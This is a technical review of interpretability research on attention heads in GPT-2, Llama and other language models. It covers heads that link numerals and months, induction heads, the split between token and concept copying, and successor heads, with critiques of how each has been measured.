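Heads 1.5 and 4.4 are the two heads in GPT-2 Small that link numerals with numerals and months with months, but not names with names. They also link number words with earlier number words, and the month results were similar for full names and abbreviations. Repeated filler words do not attend to their earlier copies, and tokens do not all attend a fixed number of positions back. These controls make it unlikely that either head simply matches similar tokens or counts positions.

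Lan and Barez then put numerals in random order and months in calendar order in the same prompt. Head 1.5 still linked numerals with numerals and months with months, but head 4.4 linked only the months. Lan and Barez concluded that 1.5 detects similar members of a sequence, while 4.4 detects adjacent ones. In the extended work, head 5.25 of Llama-2-7B behaved like 4.4. This makes 4.4's behavior less likely to be peculiar to one small model, but the evidence for 5.25 has the same gaps.

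Head 4.4 attended less strongly between number words than between numerals. Lan and Barez took this as a sign that the head matters more for numerals, but in their later ablations, removing it from the intact model hurt performance more on number words. The strength of a head's attention is evidently a poor predictor of how much the model's performance depends on it.

In the earlier hackathon report, L and colleagues proposed a broader role for the early heads, which they called "similarity detection" heads. In their "Adam is 1" prompts, they saw these heads link digits to digits, "is" to "is" and names to names. The link between names was weak, and it was strongest in head 1.5. Lan and Barez later reported no such link.

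The two accounts may disagree less than they seem to. Both rely on heatmaps, in which one person may see a weak link and another may see none. A score of 0.02 for names and 0.20 for numerals, for example, would fit both accounts. L and colleagues also overlaid several heads in one picture, using a different colour for each. The prompts differ too, with names four tokens apart in one account and usually five in the other.

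### Heads 7.11, 9.1 and 10.7

Heads 1.5 and 4.4 attend between the items of a sequence. To predict the next item, the model also needs information about those items at the last token of the prompt. Lan and Barez think the early heads identify the items, head 7.11 picks out the recent ones, and head 9.1 concentrates on the latest.

Head 7.11 mostly attends from each token to the one before it. At the last token, however, it attends to the sequence items, and more to recent ones than to early ones. Lan and Barez suggest that the head may either pass the items on in order or detect the place in the template where a number should come next. L and colleagues noticed that 7.11 attended more strongly when other words separated the numbers than in a bare sequence. The head also responded to their "A is A" prompt, which contained no numbers, so the template explanation seems more likely.

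They considered two other explanations for how the middle-layer heads, including 7.11, behave. The heads might attend to a fixed position near the end, although the bare sequences gave evidence against this. Or each head might attend to a particular number wherever it appears. In their picture, a different head stood out for each digit except 3. Rotating the numbers through the positions would test this.

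Head 9.1 attends from the last token almost exclusively to the most recent number, and it tends to write the next number in counting order. Its attention to the latest item may be weaker for months. In a rising sequence, the most recent number is also the largest, so these prompts do not show whether the head attends to that number because of its position or its value. A sequence such as "2 5 3 4" would separate the two, because the last number is 4 and the largest is 5.

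In the hackathon report's oddest result, head 10.7 attended strongly to "Five" after "One is 1" but not after "one is 1". The word before "is" is also capitalized in "Adam is 1", but 10.7 did not attend to it strongly. So neither a capital letter nor a number word seems to be enough on its own. The head may respond only when both are present, which would make it sensitive to a combination of format and content. It could equally be responding to some other difference between a few prompts, such as what the model was about to predict.

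### What the shuffling test leaves open

Head 1.5 could be separating numerals from months by notation or by category. Notation alone can't explain why it links months to each other, because names are also capitalized words and the head doesn't link them. Notation could still explain why it links numerals, and a head with several sensitivities might match digits by notation and months by category.

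Head 1.5 might also be responding to the slot an item fills in the sentence. Numerals and months both come after "in", while names do not, so a head that responds to the slot would link both types of item and ignore names. A mixed prompt rules this out only if numerals and months alternate in the same slot, as in "Table lost in 2. Lamp lost in March. Chair lost in 3." The early heads did not respond to the "A is A" prompt, which is weak evidence against this explanation. The slot can't fully explain head 4.4's behavior, because shuffling the numerals doesn't change the slots.

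It is also unclear whether head 4.4 responds to order. Lan and Barez shuffled only the numerals, so the head may not need months to be in order.

Averaging could also exaggerate the effect of shuffling, because the published heatmaps average attention at each position over many prompts. Suppose a head always puts 0.30 of its attention on the number one below the query, wherever that number is. For "2 3 4 5", with the 5 as the query, the heatmap shows 0.30 at the position just before it. If each prompt instead has the same four numbers in a random order, the last number is the 2 a quarter of the time, and the list has no number one below it. Otherwise, that number is equally likely to be in any of the three earlier positions. Each position therefore averages 0.30 × ¾ × ⅓, or 0.075, and the link seems to have largely disappeared although the head has not changed. Averaging over pairs with the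 same difference in value, instead of pairs in the same positions, would avoid this problem.

Even if 4.4 really does stop linking shuffled numerals, the reason may not be order. In "2 3 4 5", each number is larger than the last and also differs from it by only 1. In "4 2 5 3", neither is true throughout. Two more prompts separate the properties:

| Prompt | Numbers rise throughout | Neighbours differ by 1 |
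|---|---|---|
| 2 3 4 5 | yes | yes |
| 2 4 6 8 | yes | no |
| 5 4 3 2 | no | yes |
| 4 2 5 3 | no | no |

A head that responds to rising order links the numbers in the first two prompts, and a head that responds to closeness links them in the first and third. GPT-2 Small needs longer versions of these prompts. L and colleagues found that it could barely continue "2 4 6" even with six or more numbers. Lan and Barez used eight numbers for falling sequences, compared with four for rising ones, to bring the probability of the right answer above 90% on most prompts. They also found that head 4.4 was not among the most important heads for falling sequences. This is consistent with head 4.4 responding to direction, but it does not show where the head attends when the numbers fall.

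These patterns include no attention between notations, so they can't show whether head 1.5 would link 4 to "three" as strongly as to 3. This is the largest gap for the question of format. Tests to fill it should be fairly easy to run, since L and colleagues published their code and the tests mostly need new prompts.

### Whether attention weights explain behaviour

Even if better prompts established exactly what head 1.5 attends to, they would not show that this attention explains the model's answer. Researchers have disagreed about whether attention explains a model's output since Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* in 2019. Jain and Wallace mainly studied BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions before a single attention layer combines the results.

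Their first test compared attention weights with other measures of how much each word matters, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and this removal measure was about 0.34 on short film-review sentences and between 0.05 and 0.14 on newsgroup posts.

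The second test changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste". Jain and Wallace found a very different set of weights, with strong attention to "was", that gave the same prediction. Shuffling that review's weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Someone who saw only the second set of weights would have drawn a different conclusion about why the model classified the review as negative.

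According to Dangal and Shakya's summary of the exchange, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results do not fully refute an explanatory role for attention. There is a good case for this, because the actual weights may have contributed to the answer even if other weights would have led to the same one. The results do show that the answer did not depend on those exact weights.

Another of Jain and Wallace's results helps explain the weak correlations. They repeated the test with a simpler network in which each position holds information about only its own word. The correlation between attention and a gradient-based estimate of how sensitive the prediction is to each word rose from about 0.4 to 0.69 on the film-review sentences, and from about 0.1 to 0.65 on the newsgroup posts. In a BiLSTM, the position of "waste" also holds information about the words around it, so attention to the position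 is not simply attention to the word. Transformers have the same problem, and it probably gets worse with depth. The pattern of 9.1 therefore seems to call for more caution than that of 1.5, which has only one layer before it.

More recent tests on language models have given mixed results. *ICE* (2026) tests whether the words an explanation ranks as important affect the model's answer, and treats a win rate below 50% as a sign that the explanation misleads. In one set of tests on GPT-2, attention-based rankings had a win rate of 70.8% on news articles but 44.0% on long film reviews. For Llama 3.2, the win rate ranged from 53.2% on short film-review sentences to 86.4% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the misleading rankings came from gradients. This slightly weakens Jain and Wallace's case, because gradients were one of the measures they compared attention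 with, though they got similar results when they removed words instead.

Dangal and Shakya added a fixed amount to the attention scores of common function tokens, such as "the", "of" and commas, in every head and layer. At the strongest setting, the average attention weight on these tokens rose by 16 to 24% in the models they checked. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B, and may have become worse in Llama 3.2 3B. In OPT-1.3B, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. However, inserting commas at clause boundaries did help. They conclude that function tokens contribute through the information stored at their positions, not through the amount of attention they receive.

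That conclusion is too broad for a question about one head, because raising the same scores in every head at once could help some heads and disrupt others. The check on attention weights covered a distance of five tokens, while the null results were for distances of 40 to 90, and the Llama results each come from two random seeds. The experiment is good evidence against treating average attention as a measure of importance, but it does not show that changing where head 4.4 attends would have no effect on the model.

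Jain and Wallace's objection applies to anyone who infers from a heatmap why a model gave its answer. It applies less to a claim such as "head 1.5 attends from numerals to earlier numerals", which describes only where the head attends.

Newer methods try to explain the attention itself. They break the residual stream into features, which are directions that represent recognizable properties, and identify which pairs of features produce a high attention score. Kamath and colleagues used this approach to find two separate matches behind "Aunt Mary Sue". *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a related idea to layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. It connects features using only the model's weights, without running any text, and reports that the connections are often somewhat meaningful. The QK circuits, which determine what a head attends to, were generally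 harder to interpret than the OV circuits.

Such a method could show whether head 1.5 matches 3 with 2 because of a feature for digits, a feature for numbers in any notation, or both. It might also show that a single head is the wrong unit to study. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread lists among its open questions how attention patterns form and whether models spread one attention feature across several heads or layers. If they do, head 1.5 may be only part of a number-matching mechanism, and the other heads involved may respond to different notations.

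## Repeated-token prompts: copying the same token or the same meaning

The most common test for attention heads uses a repeated list of random tokens instead of a number sequence. The experimenter puts the list in the prompt twice and records where each head attends during the second copy. A very short prompt might be "lamp river seven cloud lamp river seven cloud". At the second "river", a duplicate-token head attends to the first "river". An induction head attends to the first "seven", the token that followed the first "river", and makes the model more likely to write "seven" next.

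A random list rules out many of the usual explanations for a link between two tokens. But the two occurrences of "river" have the same form and meaning, so a head that links them could be responding to either.

### The prefix-matching score

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned the test into a measurement. They draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the least common ones, repeat the list four times, and put a start-of-sequence marker in front. If the list has n tokens, the token at position i last occurred at i − n, and the token after that occurrence is at i − n + 1. The prefix-matching score is the attention weight on such followers, averaged over every query i in the second and later copies:

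prefix matching = averageᵢ ( Σₖ Aᵢ,ᵢ₋ₖₙ₊₁ )

Here k = 1, 2, … counts back through the earlier copies. Olsson and colleagues describe the score as an average over all relevant entries of the attention pattern. A literal average could not exceed 0.5, because a query in the fourth copy has to divide its weight among three followers. They report scores as high as 0.94, so they seem to have added up the weights for each query, as above. A head that spread its attention evenly over the whole prompt would score about 0.03.

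The start-of-sequence marker is the attention sink. Without it, some heads that match prefixes in real text get misleadingly low scores. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that only about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, though some reach 0.98.

The tokens are random because in ordinary text a head could attend to an earlier token for reasons other than repetition. After "The cat sat on the", a head might attend to an earlier "mat" because a mat is a plausible thing to sit on, whether or not the sentence has appeared before. In a random list, "seven" is no more plausible after "river" than any other token, so only repetition can lead the model to favour it. Feucht and colleagues take their random tokens from a shuffled real document, which avoids tokens that the model rarely saw in training.

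Shuffling removes the meaning of the text, but it does not remove the meaning of each token. "River" still means river.

### Two meanings of "induction head"

The term "induction head" has two definitions, which rest on different evidence. Elhage and colleagues used it for a mechanism in very small models. In a prompt such as "river seven ... river", a head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "seven" also holds the information that "river" came before it. A head in a later layer matches the current "river" with that information, so "river" can attend to "seven" even though the two tokens don't resemble each other.

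Olsson and colleagues instead define an induction head by its behaviour, as a head that matches prefixes on repeated random tokens and also raises the logit of the token it attends to. This definition works for models of any size, but it doesn't specify the head's mechanism or its behaviour on other text.

Exact matching explains only part of what induction heads do, even in two-layer models. In a replication included in Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced an induction head's attention scores with an idealized rule that attends to the first token and to whatever followed an exact match. This recovered about 65% of the performance lost when the head is removed. Allowing for matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The head also copied tokens somewhat loosely, mixing some that have similar meanings.

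Matches longer than one token are common in larger models too. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a prompt that repeated a phrase from Shakespeare seven times. One head in layer 15 attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and another to all of them about equally. When they scrambled the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to it, although it contained the same tokens. They then mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase, each repeated three times. After a few repetitions, one head attended from each token mainly to the tokens that had followed it in earlier copies of the same version. The standard score hides these differences because it adds up the weights on all earlier copies.

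### Heads that attend to the earlier copy

A duplicate-token head attends to the earlier copy of the token itself, so the experimenter averages Aᵢ,ᵢ₋ₖₙ instead of Aᵢ,ᵢ₋ₖₙ₊₁.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found heads that detect repeated tokens in GPT-2 Small while studying sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To answer "Mary", the model has to detect that "John" occurs twice. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and write the position of the first. Some induction heads supply the same information by attending to "went", the token after the first "John". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the duplicate-token heads as 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0, and the induction heads as 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9.

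Head 0.1 is in the first layer, where the residual stream holds only the token's embedding and its position. It therefore can't respond to meaning that depends on context, such as whether "bank" refers to a river or to money. It could still link "dog" to " Dog" if the model gives the two tokens similar embeddings. Kamoda and colleagues measured the head's preference for identical tokens, but that doesn't show how much the score falls when only the capitalization changes.

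Head 0.1 also appears in the study of number sequences, possibly because of the choice of prompts. L and colleagues corrupted "1 2 3 4" by repeating an item, as in "1 2 3 3". Head 0.1 was among the ten most important heads for digits, number words, months and days of the week, with restoration scores between 0.03 and 0.13, compared with 0.21 to 0.30 for head 9.1. Only the corrupted prompt contains a duplicate, so a head that detects duplicates would matter in this comparison even if it played no part in counting. A corrupted prompt without a repeat, such as "8 1 4", avoids this problem.

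The label "duplicate-token head" may also be too coarse. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split the weights of GPT-2 Small's heads into simpler components. They identified a component that handles duplicate names in head 3.0 and one that handles induction in head 5.5. Both feed a later head, 8.6. If one component of a head is specific to names, a score averaged over random tokens could miss it.

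### "A is A" as a control for templates

Prompts such as "Adam is 1. Bob is 2. Claire is 3." repeat the exact word "is". An induction head can attend from the latest "is" to the number after an earlier "is" without responding to numbers at all. L and colleagues thought head 5.5 was probably doing something like this.

To find out which heads merely followed the pattern "X is Y", the researchers used a prompt that repeats "A is A" four times and ends with "A is". The corrupted version ends with "B is", and the model predicts "B". They used only this prompt because activation patching needs a predictable answer and a corruption that reliably changes it, and they found such pairs hard to construct. Heads 7.11 and 8.11 responded to this prompt too, but the early "similarity detection" heads did not.

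That absence is hard to interpret, because "A is A" contains identical tokens and heads that detect similarity should have responded to them. Those heads may have attended to the repeated tokens without affecting the choice between "A" and "B", in which case patching would not identify them. The prompt also can't distinguish a head that follows the template from one that copies a repeated token, since both lead to "A".

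Patching requires a predictable answer, but measuring attention does not. "Adam is red. Bob is tall. Claire is French. Don is" has no correct continuation and no repeated word after "is", and an experimenter could generate hundreds of prompts like it. If 7.11 attends to "red", "tall" and "French" as strongly as it does to numbers, it is following the template.

### Why passing the test does not settle the question

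Olsson and colleagues had direct evidence that a head can pass the random-token test and still respond to meaning. They picked out three heads in a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score | Behaviour on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying head | 0.75 | 0.89 | Repeats names and phrases word for word |
| Translation head | 0.85 | 0.20 | Attends to the word that comes next in another language |
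| Pattern-matching head | 0.94 | 0.69 | Attends to earlier lines with the same combination of categories |

The copying score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to, relative to other tokens. The literal copier has the lowest prefix-matching score of the three.

Olsson and colleagues tested the translation head on the same sentence in English, French and German. As the model processed the later versions, the head attended to the word in an earlier version that matched the meaning of the next word, so its attention moved back and forth where the word order differed. The head did not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, and they guess that later layers process its output further.

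The test of the pattern-matching head used lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination of categories, often skipping lines that shared a word but had a different combination. These examples are hand-picked, so they do not show how common such heads are, but they do show that a head with a high prefix-matching score may match by token, meaning or category.

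If each repeat is exact, a repeated-token test cannot distinguish copying the same token from copying the same meaning, whatever kind of token it uses. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports this test on SpiritLM, a model that processes both text and speech. Prefix-matching heads were distributed similarly for text tokens, speech tokens and a mixture of the two, although the scores varied in strength. But a speech token always recurred as the same speech token. Detecting a head that links a spoken word to its written form would need a different test.

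A test can separate form from meaning by using pairs that share only one of them. "Neige" and "snow" share a meaning but no tokens. Synonyms do nearly the same within one language. "Snow" and "SNOW" share a meaning and, apart from case, their letters, but usually not their tokens. Repeated nonsense strings share tokens but have no meaning, and "cardinals" has the same tokens whether it refers to birds, clergy or a sports team.

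### Token copying and concept copying

Feucht and colleagues built their dual-route study around words that take up several tokens. The name refers to a theory of reading in which people can either sound out a word letter by letter or recognize it whole. Similarly, a model could copy "waxwing" (a bird) one token at a time, as "w", "ax" and "wing", or copy the whole word as a unit.

To separate the two, they place a word after a run of random tokens and then repeat the run. Suppose the run ends in "bar". The clean prompt is

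… bar w ax wing | … bar w

with a newline in place of the vertical line. The corrupted prompt has the same second half, but different random tokens replace everything before the newline, so "waxwing" never appears in full. The researchers copy one head's output at the second "bar" from the clean run into the corrupted run. They then check the model's prediction one step later, after it has read "w".

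If the head had copied only the token "w", its output would be of little use at this point, since "w" is already there. If the head makes "ax" more likely, it was probably carrying the whole word. For a word c with tokens c₁, c₂ and so on, the concept-copying score of a head is

concept copying = average over words of [ P(c₂ with the head patched) − P(c₂ without patching) ]

The token-copying score uses a run of random tokens r₁, r₂, … in place of the word and measures the very next token:

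token copying = average over runs of [ P(r₁ with the head patched) − P(r₁ without patching) ]

The words were 1,024 names and other subjects from a dataset of facts. Feucht and colleagues use the term "concept induction heads" for the heads that score highest on the first measure and "token induction heads" for those that score highest on the second. Concept induction heads differ from concept-vector heads, which researchers select by comparing outputs across prompt formats.

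A head could raise the probability of "ax" because it copies several tokens at once, whatever they are. To check for this, the researchers measured the effect on r₂, the second token of a random run. In all four models tested, the largest effects on r₂ were at most a third as large as those for real words.

Single heads have small effects, however. In Llama-2-7b, head 14.1 has the highest concept-copying score, about ten times the next one, but that score is only 0.0011, which means that patching the head raises the probability of the second token by about a tenth of a percentage point. The case for concept heads therefore depends mostly on experiments that change many heads together.

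Few heads rank near the top on both scores. Across all heads, the two scores are negatively correlated in Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. Concept heads cluster in the early-to-middle layers, while token heads are more scattered and occur more often in late layers.

### Attention to the next token or the last

Token heads and concept heads also tend to attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". Models generally assemble the meaning of a word at its last token, so a head that copies meanings should attend there.

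Feucht and colleagues measured this with value-weighted attention from the end of the repeated run. The next-token score is the attention on r₁, much as in prefix matching, and the last-token score is the attention on the final token of a real word. In Llama-2-7b, token copying correlates with next-token attention at r = 0.63, and concept copying correlates with last-token attention at r = 0.44. These correlations account for about 40% and 19% of the variance, so attention is useful evidence but a poor substitute for patching, especially for concept heads. Part of the weakness may come from attention spreading over the word, since "window" and "p" already make what follows fairly predictable.

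The standard prefix-matching test would miss many concept heads in multi-token words, because it counts only attention to the first token. In a single-token word, the first and last tokens are the same, so attention can't distinguish the two kinds of head.

### Removing each set of heads

To find out what the heads are for, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list with the last entry missing. The second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalized versions or exact copies. Another version used nonsense made of random tokens. They excluded pairs that begin with the same token, except in the copying tasks, because a model could get those right by copying that token. They then ablated the top-ranked heads of each kind. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

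| Second list | Shared with the first list | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English translations | Meaning | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Synonyms | Meaning | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Antonyms | Related meaning | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Capitalized words | Meaning and letters | Little change | Little change |
| Exact English copies | Meaning and tokens | Little change | Little change |
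| Exact nonsense copies | Tokens | Copying fails | Little change |

The row for exact English copies is the most useful for anyone who tests models with repeated words. Removing either set of heads does little harm, because the other set can do the task. An experimenter who ablated only token heads and tested only English copying would conclude that those heads were unimportant.

Without its token heads, a model can still repeat the meaning of a text. Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads from Llama-2-7b and asked it to copy a sentence from a novel. The model dropped "not without pleasure", changed "in many cases" to "many times" and rearranged the rest. Llama-3-8b was asked to copy a short Python loop and wrote a one-line version that does the same thing. It also copied a list of words correctly but left out the numbers in front of them.

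These are selected examples, so the accuracy results are better evidence. Feucht and colleagues chose 32 heads because that number produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether, and Llama-3-8b was the only model whose rewritten code was equivalent to the original.

In both Llama models, the top concept head is also the top function-vector head by a wide margin. A function-vector head's output makes the model perform a task shown by examples. Removing function-vector heads also damages translation, so some of the loss of accuracy could come from losing the information that the task is translation, rather than the meaning of the word.

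### Meaning without a language

Patching between languages helps separate these explanations. Feucht and colleagues took one prompt that translates a word from Spanish to Italian and another that translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. They copied the outputs of the concept heads from the last token of the first prompt into the second, and repeated this for each token the model generated.

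If the heads carry an Italian word, the model should output Italian. If they carry the task, it should translate the Japanese word into Italian. If they carry only a meaning, it should express the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. In an example on Feucht and colleagues' project page, the model writes the Chinese word for "child" after they patch from a prompt about "niño".

The effect was strongest with about 80 heads, when the model gave the patched meaning in Chinese almost 40% of the time, close to its ordinary accuracy at translating from Japanese to Chinese (Feucht, 2026, *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*). Patching function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one instead made the model give the original word in English rather than Russian. This did not work for every pair of languages. For example, it failed to switch the answer from Chinese to Italian.

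Later studies of translation fit this division fairly well. *Translation Heads* (2026) reports that only 5 to 10 heads in Gemma-3-12B contribute strongly to translation, and that separate heads handle the target language and the meaning. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the most important translation heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya are largely the same across language pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten strongest translation heads had 5.2 times as large an effect on translation as on a cross-lingual control task that involved no translation.

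The weights of the two kinds of head also extract different information from other text. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, summed the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads and applied the result to Llama-2-7b's internal states. Accuracy on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing then reached 80%, compared with 47% for the raw states. The token heads' matrices worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Either set worked for plural nouns, which makes sense because a plural changes both spelling and meaning.

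The combined matrix does not establish that the model keeps meaning and spelling separate. Feucht points out that the matrix uses the full number of dimensions, so it does not isolate a true subspace. Reducing it to 256 of 4,096 dimensions neither lowered nor raised accuracy.

### Where the distinction is weak

Some heads copy both tokens and words. Head 11.2 of Llama-2-7b has the third-highest token-copying score, yet it also attends to "ane" in "windowpane". Head 13.23, a concept head, gives some attention to the next token. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads copy whatever comes next, whether that is a token or a word. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, so concept heads may develop from token-copying heads.

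The separation between token heads and concept heads is also weaker for single-token words. When the French words were single tokens, removing concept heads did less damage to translation, and token heads may have helped. Tests of numbers and months therefore use prompts where the distinction is least clear, because experimenters deliberately choose single-token items to keep positions aligned.

Results also differ between models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also harmed nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models, and that its two kinds of copying may not have fully separated.

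### Testing what the head matches

Most of this evidence concerns what a head copies, which depends on the OV circuit, and is less informative about how the head finds the word. In the copying scores, the random run before "waxwing" repeats exactly, so a head can locate the word by matching tokens. In the vocabulary lists, "10." marks the right entry in both lists. A concept head could therefore find its target by format and then copy its content. Olsson and colleagues' translation head is better evidence of matching by meaning, but it is a single head tested on a few sentences, and its attention moved through the translations in roughly the original order.

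A test of the QK circuit would change the form of the token that the head has to match. For numbers, one such prompt is:

"3 lamp. 7 apple. 5 chair. seven"

An induction head that matches by value attends from "seven" to "apple", the word after the earlier 7, while one that matches only tokens has no earlier match. A duplicate-token head that responds to value attends from "seven" to the 7. The numbers are out of order so that a head can't succeed by continuing the sequence, and the order of the pairs changes from prompt to prompt so that it can't succeed by attending a fixed distance back.

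The score needs two comparison prompts. One ends with "nine", which has no match, and measures how much attention "apple" gets anyway. The other ends with " 7" and measures the attention "apple" gets after an exact repeat. If a head gives "apple" 0.60 of its attention after " 7", 0.45 after "seven" and 0.05 after "nine", its response to the number word is (0.45 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or about 73% of its response to the digit. A value near zero would mean the head depends on the token rather than its meaning, provided that the model can solve the task. The same design works for "snow" and "SNOW", or for "neige" and "snow", with attention measured at the last token of any word that the tokenizer splits.

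## Testing what a head writes: numbers, months and the next item

If a head attends from "seven" back to an earlier "7", its QK circuit has matched the two by value, but what it writes could still depend on notation. For example, it might make "8" more likely after a digit but do nothing useful after a number word. The attention weights alone would not show this difference.

Choosing heads by attention alone can also pick out the wrong ones. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for heads that continue sequences of numbers, days and months in three models with about a billion active parameters. A head that turns 3 into 4 should attend to the 3, so Xu picked the five heads in each model that attended most selectively from the last item to itself. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate put 91% of its attention on the previous token and 7% on the item. In OLMoE, removing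 the five chosen heads lowered accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points, while removing heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 57.6. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) uses "successor-like" only as a name for a pattern of attention between adjacent tokens, without assuming that the head increments anything.

### Reading the output from the weights

Because the OV circuit's matrices are fixed, an experimenter can feed it a token's vector directly and see which tokens it would promote, without running a prompt. The simplest version uses the token's embedding, W_E t:

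W_U W_OV W_E t

Here W_OV is the product W_O W_V, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which converts a vector into logits. Repeating this calculation for every token gives a table of scores for pairs of input and output tokens. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes this approach.

The difficulty is that most heads never receive a raw embedding, because the first MLP has already changed it considerably. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, therefore pass the embedding through that MLP first. They call the result the effective OV circuit:

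ℓ(t) = W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E t)

For the token "Monday", the calculation goes as follows:

1. Look up the embedding of "Monday".
2. Pass it through the first MLP.
3. Multiply the result by the head's W_OV. This gives the vector that the head would write if all its attention were on "Monday".
4. Multiply by W_U to get a logit for every token.
5. Compare the logits of the seven days. If "Tuesday" has the highest, the head has moved from Monday to the next day.

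The head might only be passing on an answer that was already present before step 3. Gould and colleagues checked for this in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B by decoding the internal state just after the first MLP. This produced the next item less than 1% of the time. The predictions typically completed common word pairs, such as "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday".

The method works only for single tokens, and it leaves out both what the surrounding text has added to them and any effect the head has through later layers.

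### The successor score

A successor head turns an item in an ordinal sequence into the next one. Gould and colleagues measure this with the successor score, the proportion of items for which the effective OV circuit gives the next item a higher logit than any other item in the same sequence. A head that scores above one half counts as a successor head.

The tests used eight kinds of sequence: numerals from 1 to 200, number words up to "twenty", ordinal words up to "tenth", days, months, abbreviations of both, and letters. Days and months wrap around, so "Sunday" leads to "Monday" and "December" to "January", but the other sequences end at their last item. Successor heads, which write the next item in a sequence, appear in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They are rare within a model, and some models, such as GPT-2 Large, have none. In Pythia-1.4B,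 head 12.0 scores eight times as high as the next-best head.

A head that could increment only digits might well qualify on the overall score, because numerals make up about two thirds of the items, before counting variants with different spaces and capitals. The scores for the separate sequences are more useful for a question about format, and Gould and colleagues report those for the best heads in three models.

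The score also has a blind spot, because items compete only with others from their own sequence. Suppose a head receives "three" and gives these logits (the figures are invented):

| Output token | Logit |
|---|---|
| fourth | 7.6 |
| four | 7.1 |
| 4 | 6.4 |
| five | 5.8 |

The head passes because it promotes "four" more than any other number word, but the token it promotes most is "fourth". A high successor score shows that the head advances the value, but doesn't show whether it keeps the format.

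### A replication with wider competition

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Emmanuel Ameisen and Joshua Batson repeated the test on an 18-layer model. They added Roman numerals and let items of every kind compete, which removes the blind spot. The best head still mapped about 80% of items to their successors. The second-best mapped about 60%, and its errors mostly stayed within related categories, such as numerals and number words.

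Even the best head promoted tokens in several formats. Given "1", it promoted "2" most, but also "two", "second" and "February", along with later numerals such as "3". It almost always suppressed earlier items in the same list. The head seems to write both a next position that applies to many sequences and a boost for the sequence it was given.

The researchers found a similar division in patterns that recur across the tables of all the model's heads. One pattern advanced the position but only partly preserved which sequence the item belonged to, so that 1 led to "2", "two" and "second". Another preserved the category but not the position.

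A head could score well on this test and still be irrelevant, for example if it never attends to sequence items or if its output is too small to matter. In this model, the three heads with the highest scores ranked first, third and fifth by the effect of ablating each head. The researchers ask readers to treat all their findings as preliminary, like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

### Splitting an item into position and sequence

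If a head can increment both "February" and "2", the model may represent each item as a sum of two parts, one for its position and one for the sequence it belongs to. Gould and colleagues tested this in Pythia-1.4B. Write r(t) for the output of the first MLP for token t. They trained two linear maps, P for position and S for sequence, which together add up to the identity, so that P r(t) + S r(t) = r(t). If the split is real, parts from different items should combine:

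P r("February") + S r("Monday") ≈ r("Tuesday")

The position comes from "February", the second month, and the sequence comes from "Monday". The researchers used a separately trained decoder to see which token each combined vector stood for, and it gave the right token for all 500 held-out pairs.

Roman numerals were a harder test because the two maps had not been trained on them. The researchers took the position part from a Roman numeral and the sequence part from the first item of each familiar sequence. VII combined with "one" gave "seven", and III combined with "January" gave "March". They report that every combination worked except those with I, V and X.

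The three numerals that failed, I, V and X, gave 9, 22 and 24 when combined with "1". These are their positions in the alphabet. Each numeral is also a single capital letter, and without context the token could mean either. A head that mishandles V in this test may therefore still handle it correctly in "Chapter V".

The model may also represent position for words that don't belong to a sequence. In informal tests, combining the position part of "triangle" with "1" gave 3, and doing the same with "week" gave 7.

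These results concern what the vectors represent. When Gould and colleagues passed the recombined vectors through the successor head itself, it gave the correct next item for 90% of the held-out pairs but only 12.5% of the Roman-numeral combinations, even though training had explicitly rewarded recombined vectors for producing the same head output as real ones. They attribute this to P capturing slightly more than position, and to the decoder ignoring the excess while the head does not.

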